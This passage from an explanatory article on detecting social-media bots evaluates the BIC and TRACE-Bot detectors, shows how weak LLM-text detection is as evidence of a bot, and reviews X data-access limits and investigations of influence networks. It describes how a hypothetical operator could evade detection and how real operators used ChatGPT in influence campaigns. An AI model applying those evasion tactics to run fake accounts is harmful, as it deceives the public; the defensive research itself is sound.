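| Three neural detectors | 0.961 to 0.969 | 0.714 to 0.722 |
| Five detectors built without these messages | 0.603 to 0.700 | 0.543 to 0.620 |

The linguistic features worked well on text from familiar generators, even though the LLMs had been imitating specific people. On real bots, these features did little better than detectors that had never seen the training messages. The neural detectors also did much worse on real bots but kept a useful advantage.

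The fox8 scores are an imperfect measure of how well these detectors recognise LLM text. Yang and Menczer are sure that ChatGPT wrote the self-revealing tweets, but they can't guarantee that it wrote all the others. If a person wrote one of the bots' tweets, a detector would lose points for correctly labelling it human. The human tweets also date from years before the bots' tweets, so differences in topic might raise a detector's score.

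### From machine-written text to a bot account

Even a perfect detector of LLM text could not reliably tell bots from people, because people also post text that an LLM wrote or edited. Yang and Menczer's search for ChatGPT's refusals showed that many people share its answers. Others use an LLM to translate a post or correct its grammar. Zhou and Zhan included such cases in their dataset by having an LLM proofread each human post and change as little as possible. In a post reporting earthquake victims, for example, the LLM corrected "has grown up to 319" to "has grown to 319". About half of the posts came back unchanged.

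Dawkins and colleagues point out that LLMs help people write in a language they don't know well, and that detectors may wrongly flag some groups more often than others. They recommend treating machine authorship as one piece of evidence among several. *TRACE-Bot* (2026), a detector for LLM-driven bots, assumes that an LLM writes these bots' tweets, but it combines text scores with an account's behaviour.

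A bot's posts also don't have to be machine-written. On average, 38% of a fox8 account's tweets were retweets or quotes of other tweets, which people may have written.

People also post text written by LLMs, so knowing that an LLM wrote a post is only limited evidence that it came from a bot. Suppose, as an invented example, that bots publish 2% of all posts and use an LLM for 60% of them, while people use one for 10% of theirs. If a perfect detector finds that an LLM wrote a post, the odds that it came from a bot increase by a factor of 0.60/0.10 = 6, which raises the probability from 2% to 11%.

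Now replace the perfect detector with one that is right 72% of the time on both kinds of text, about as good as the trained detector was on fine-tuned GPT-4o. It flags 54% of the bots' posts:

$$0.60\times0.72+0.40\times0.28=0.544$$

It also flags 32% of people's posts:

$$0.10\times0.72+0.90\times0.28=0.324$$

A flag then multiplies the odds that the post came from a bot by only 1.7, raising the probability from 2% to 3.3%. If people used LLMs for 30% of their posts, even a perfect detector would only double the odds.

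## What more posts and other signals add

Suppose an operator runs 300 accounts on X to promote an investment scheme. One poses as a teacher named Marta and posts "Bus was so late I finished my book at the stop". The operator copied this line from a real user, so a detector needs evidence beyond the text.

### One bot and four kinds of evidence

With Marta's last 200 posts, a detector may find a few that praise the scheme. It may also find that she claims to teach in Leeds one day and drive a lorry in Ohio the next, because the operator copies posts from different people. Collecting 200 posts used to take as few as two requests, since Twitter's interface returned up to 100 tweets per request (De Nicola, Petrocchi and Pratelli, 2025, *On the efficacy of old features for the detection of new bots*).

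Marta's profile might show that her account is three weeks old and follows 3,000 people but has only 12 followers. A single request returns all of this. Her posts come with timestamps, which might show that she posts every 20 minutes, day and night.

Contacts take longer to collect. The accounts that Marta follows may include hundreds that joined the same week she did. The interface returned 1,000 account numbers per request and allowed 15 requests every 15 minutes, so her list would have taken three requests, but a detector would also have needed those accounts' profiles. Collecting Barack Obama's 130 million followers would have taken about 130,000 requests, or 90 days at the permitted rate.

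Finally, a detector could compare Marta with the other 299 accounts. If they all retweet the scheme's founder within two minutes, the group stands out, as the Rome retweeters did. But the researcher needs posts from many accounts over the same period, and must include the group's accounts in the sample before knowing which ones they are.

Evidence that is easy to collect can work fairly well even on bots that act together. De Nicola and colleagues compared profile data with four numbers from each account's last 400 tweets: the shares with a hashtag, a link or a mention, and the share that were retweets. They collected the tweets in July 2020. The table gives the balanced accuracy of a random forest.

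| Bots | Profile data | Four timeline shares |
|---|---|---|
| Bots that declare themselves | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Fake followers | 0.86 | 0.84 |
| Bots tweeting about company shares | 0.80 | 0.81 |
| Coordinated Italian retweeters | 0.78 | 0.82 |

A random forest that used only Botometer's score reached 0.56 on the Italian retweeters. The simple features had an advantage, though, because the classifiers could fit several of them to other members of the same group, whereas Botometer supplied only one precomputed score.

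### Consistency of meaning in BIC

Another clue, suggested by Marta's contradictory posts, is that posts by one person may be more consistent in meaning than posts copied from many people. Lei, Wan and colleagues (2022), in *BIC*, used this idea before ChatGPT existed to build a detector for bots that hide their own message among tweets stolen from people.

BIC uses RoBERTa to turn an account's bio and up to 200 of its tweets into vectors. Another network then updates each vector with information from the others, using a mechanism called attention. For each text *i*, the network computes a relevance score *s*ᵢⱼ for every text *j* and converts the scores into weights that add up to 1:

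$$a_{ij}=\frac{\exp(s_{ij})}{\sum_k \exp(s_{ik})}$$

Suppose Marta's bus post scores 2 with itself, 2 with a post about a delayed train and 0 with a post about the investment scheme. The weights are then 0.47, 0.47 and 0.06, so the investment post contributes little to the new vector.

For an account with 200 tweets and a bio, the weights form a 201 × 201 grid of 40,401 numbers. BIC shrinks the grid by keeping only the largest weight in each region, then converts the result into a vector that is supposed to represent the account's consistency.

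BIC measures consistency indirectly. Its network learns relevance scores between posts while training to separate bots from people, so a high score needn't mean that two posts are similar. If an account has fewer than 200 tweets, BIC fills the empty places in the grid of scores with zeros, so the grid may partly reflect how much the account has posted. People also aren't always consistent, and may post about football, work and a funeral in the same week.

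Of the three example accounts Lei and colleagues show, the advanced bot had the least consistent tweets. They also grouped accounts using only the consistency vector. The groups' match with the labels scored 0.43 on cresci-2015 and 0.33 on TwiBot-20, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means a perfect match. The vector therefore contains some information about which accounts are bots, but not enough to identify them reliably.

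The complete BIC detector also computes a vector from the account's contacts. It twice replaces the text and contact vectors with weighted mixtures of the two, then classifies the account from both vectors and the consistency vector. The table gives the detector's accuracy.

| Version | cresci-2015 | TwiBot-20 |
|---|---|---|
| Full detector | 98.35% | 87.61% |
| Without the text vector | 96.86% | 85.78% |
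| Without the contact vector | 97.16% | 85.44% |
| Best earlier detector tested | 97.15% | 86.57% |

Removing either vector lowered performance by 1.2 to 2.2 percentage points. The drop probably understates the value of text, because the version without the text vector still used the consistency vector, which BIC computes from the tweets.

BIC did much worse on newer accounts. Lei and colleagues collected 5,000 bots and 5,000 people connected with discussion of the pandemic, trained BIC on 80% of them and tested it on the rest. Its accuracy was 67.25%, compared with 66.95% for the best earlier detector and 50% for guessing. Wrong labels could explain some of the errors, but these results suggest that consistency isn't enough to detect advanced bots reliably.

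### Text and behaviour in TRACE-Bot

The detector in *TRACE-Bot*, published in April 2026, works as follows:

1. GPT-2 processes the text in the profile, such as the name, location and bio. The program averages the resulting word vectors into one.
2. The program writes the account's history as a string of letters, with O for an original tweet, R for a retweet and P for a reply. It compresses the string and records the compressed length and the ratio of compressed to original size.
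3. Two detectors of machine-written text score every tweet. One is Fast-DetectGPT, and the other is GLTR, which checks how highly a language model would have ranked each word. The program summarises an account's scores by their mean, spread, minimum, maximum and the share above a threshold.
4. A small neural network turns these numbers and the numerical profile data, such as follower counts, into a second vector. A classifier then uses both vectors.

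Compression measures how repetitive an account's behaviour is. If Marta always posts one original tweet, two retweets and a reply, a compression program can store her 200 posts, each written as one letter, as little more than "ORRP, fifty times". Suppose this takes 20 characters, while a less regular history of the same length takes 60. The compression ratios are then 0.10 and 0.30. A lower ratio means more repetitive behaviour, which suggests a bot, but as with digital DNA, a person who only retweets can also look like one.

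The researchers tested TRACE-Bot on Fox8-23, which contains the fox8 bots and an equal number of people, and on BotSim-24, which contains 1,906 simulated bots and 1,000 people. They then removed each kind of data in turn. The table gives the accuracy.

| Data used | Fox8-23 | BotSim-24 |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 98.46% | 97.50% |
| Everything except tweet scores | 98.03% | 98.45% |
| Everything except behaviour | 97.37% | 94.24% |
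| Everything except profile data | 92.76% | 78.25% |
| Profile data only | 98.46% | 99.00% |
| Behaviour only | 88.16% | 55.00% |
| Tweet scores only | 82.24% | 79.50% |

Profile data alone did as well as the full TRACE-Bot detector on Fox8-23 and better on BotSim-24. Removing the tweet scores from the full detector caused only two more errors among the 456 test accounts in Fox8-23, and it raised accuracy on BotSim-24. These results don't support the researchers' claim that TRACE-Bot's robustness comes from combining all three kinds of data.

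In another test, removing the whole behavioural channel cut accuracy to 91.89%. But that channel also carries follower counts and other numbers from the profile, so the loss doesn't show how much posting behaviour contributes.

### New bots and imitation

The fox8 bots are real, but they all belonged to one network. The researchers divided the accounts at random, so about 60% of the bots were in the training data. TRACE-Bot recognised one bot with the display name "BTC Hope" and a bio full of cryptocurrency terms, but clues like these wouldn't help it recognise Marta.

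The human accounts in Fox8-23 come from four older datasets, none collected after about 2019. The profile data include the date each account joined Twitter, so any bot that joined later would be easy to identify. The bots in BotSim-24 come from a simulation, and their profiles may have regularities that a real operator's accounts would lack.

Neither BIC nor TRACE-Bot was tested on a bot network missing from its training data. An experiment by Shevtsov and colleagues suggests how much this could matter. Their detector, which uses only profile data, had an average F1 score of 0.832 across nine datasets when they trained a separate version for each, but 0.685 when they trained one version on all nine. Even that version was trained on examples from every dataset, so a new group of bots could be harder still to detect.

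Operators can also change most of the signals that these detectors use. Marta's operator could leave the account unused for a year before activating it, write a fuller bio, vary the timing of posts and buy followers. NATO StratCom COE's *Social Media Manipulation for Sale* (2026) reports an experiment on how well platforms detect and remove bought engagement.

Some operators appear to have adapted already. Two Six Technologies' *More Sophistication, Less Slop* (2026) examined accounts on X that shared pro-Russian or pro-Chinese content and were either automated or misrepresented themselves. According to HEAL Security's summary of the report, these accounts were posting half as much as before, using more images and imitating human sleep patterns. A detector that relied on constant activity would miss them.

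Coordination is harder to hide, but the operator could spread the 300 accounts' retweets over a day instead of two minutes, and would lose only some of the burst of attention.

### What outside researchers can collect

Since 2023, researchers outside X have struggled to collect enough data for any of these methods. Tech Policy Press' *What the X Fine Reveals About Data Access Under Article 40* describes how X dismantled Twitter's free data programme and steered rejected applicants towards paid plans. NetLab UFRJ's *X/Twitter* lists the plans' limits. The last column of the table shows how many accounts a researcher could study at 200 posts each, the most BIC uses.

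| Monthly price | Posts per month | Accounts at 200 posts each |
|---|---|---|
| Free | 100 | 0 |
| $200 | 15,000 | 75 |
| $5,000 | 1,000,000 | 5,000 |

Collecting 88.2 million tweets, the number in TwiBot-22, would take more than seven years and cost about $445,000 on the $5,000 plan. Duong (2026) reports in *X replaces its $200 entry-level API plan with a pay-per-use model* that X replaced its flat-rate plans with charges based on use in April 2026. NetLab UFRJ notes that the new pricing may cost even more for some purposes.

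The European Union's Digital Services Act requires large platforms to give researchers access to public data to study certain risks to society. According to Tech Policy Press' *What the EU's X Decision Reveals About How the DSA Is Enforced*, X approved no applications before 26 January 2024 and had rejected 95.8% by May of that year. *What X's Corrected Action Under the DSA Fixes on Data Access* (Bekavac and Palmieri, 2026) reports that the European Commission fined X €120 million in December 2025, including €40 million for restricting data access. X challenged the decision in court in February 2026.

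On 15 July 2026, the Commission accepted X's revised plan to fix the problem. According to Il Sole 24 Ore, X has six months to provide access through its interface and free data for researchers, so the deadline is January 2027. Samuel (2026), in *X's Data Access Remedies Are a Win for Researchers*, warns that accepting the plan doesn't by itself guarantee access.

### A network with little to read

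Investigators can still expose suspicious networks with the data that remain. The Dutch broadcaster RTL Nieuws and Trollrensics, a firm that investigates fake accounts, identified more than 550 fake accounts on X around the Dutch election of October 2025. *Persistent Infrastructure and Cross-Border Influence Operations Targeting European Elections on X* (Voltsichina and van der Noordaa, 2026) describes how the accounts were identified and what they did next.

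The investigators started with popular posts about the election and mapped who retweeted them. The fake accounts had published more than 23,000 posts since the start of October, mostly retweets of Dutch political content. Some retweeted dozens of posts within minutes. Many claimed to be Dutch but had first names that don't exist in the Netherlands. Dozens copied the identity of one person, Laurine Hayven. At least 225 of the accounts could be traced to Nigeria.

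Before the Hungarian election of April 2026, Trollrensics noticed that some of the same accounts were following Hungarians who supported Viktor Orbán or Russia. It collected the followers of 21 of these Hungarians and checked the location X displays for each follower. It found 1,770 followers in West Africa and Asia, including 1,040 in Nigeria. Among 79 followers in Hong Kong, 20 had exactly the same bio, "Gods determine what you're going to be", ending in a Chinese full stop. None of these 20 had ever posted.

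A tweet-level detector couldn't have found those 20 accounts, because they had no tweets. It would have done little better with the Dutch retweets, whose text came from other users. Voltsichina and van der Noordaa think the accounts followed the Hungarians to make them look popular, so that X would recommend their posts to more people.

The evidence is stronger for some parts of the network than for others. Identical bios and dozens of accounts copying one person are hard to explain by chance. But many of the Nigerian followers impersonated Elon Musk and other celebrities, and ordinary scammers may have run some of these accounts. The investigators also found that 16.8% of the followers followed at least two of the 21 Hungarian accounts. They acknowledge that people with similar politics often follow the same accounts, and they give no overlap figure for comparable Hungarian accounts outside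 the network.

It is also unclear how many of the accounts were bots, because the investigators describe them both as automated and as the work of troll farms, which pay people to run fake accounts. They do not establish who was behind the network. Several experts thought Russian involvement was probable, while the Dutch intelligence service said it had no evidence of a large state-sponsored campaign against the Netherlands.

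Location and timing also provided evidence when the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, investigated accounts that posed as citizens of various countries while defending Chinese policy (FDD, 2026). X's location feature linked several of them to Hong Kong or to the Android app in China, and the accounts were most active during Chinese business hours. Those hours suggest that people ran the accounts, but an operator could also schedule a program to run at those times.

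X has made some of this work harder by hiding which users liked a post. Investigators had used that information to find coordinated accounts.

AI companies have evidence that outside researchers lack. In October 2026, OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* described a Russian and an Iranian campaign whose operators had used ChatGPT. The operators had also used it to write internal reports on their work, and those reports helped OpenAI investigate the campaigns' effects, according to NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026).

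The Russian operators ran a fake research centre in Latin America and hired local people who apparently didn't know who employed them. Antoniuk (2026) reports in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* that much of the centre's published material seems to have been original research by these employees. Even a perfect detector of machine-written text would have classified that material as human-written.
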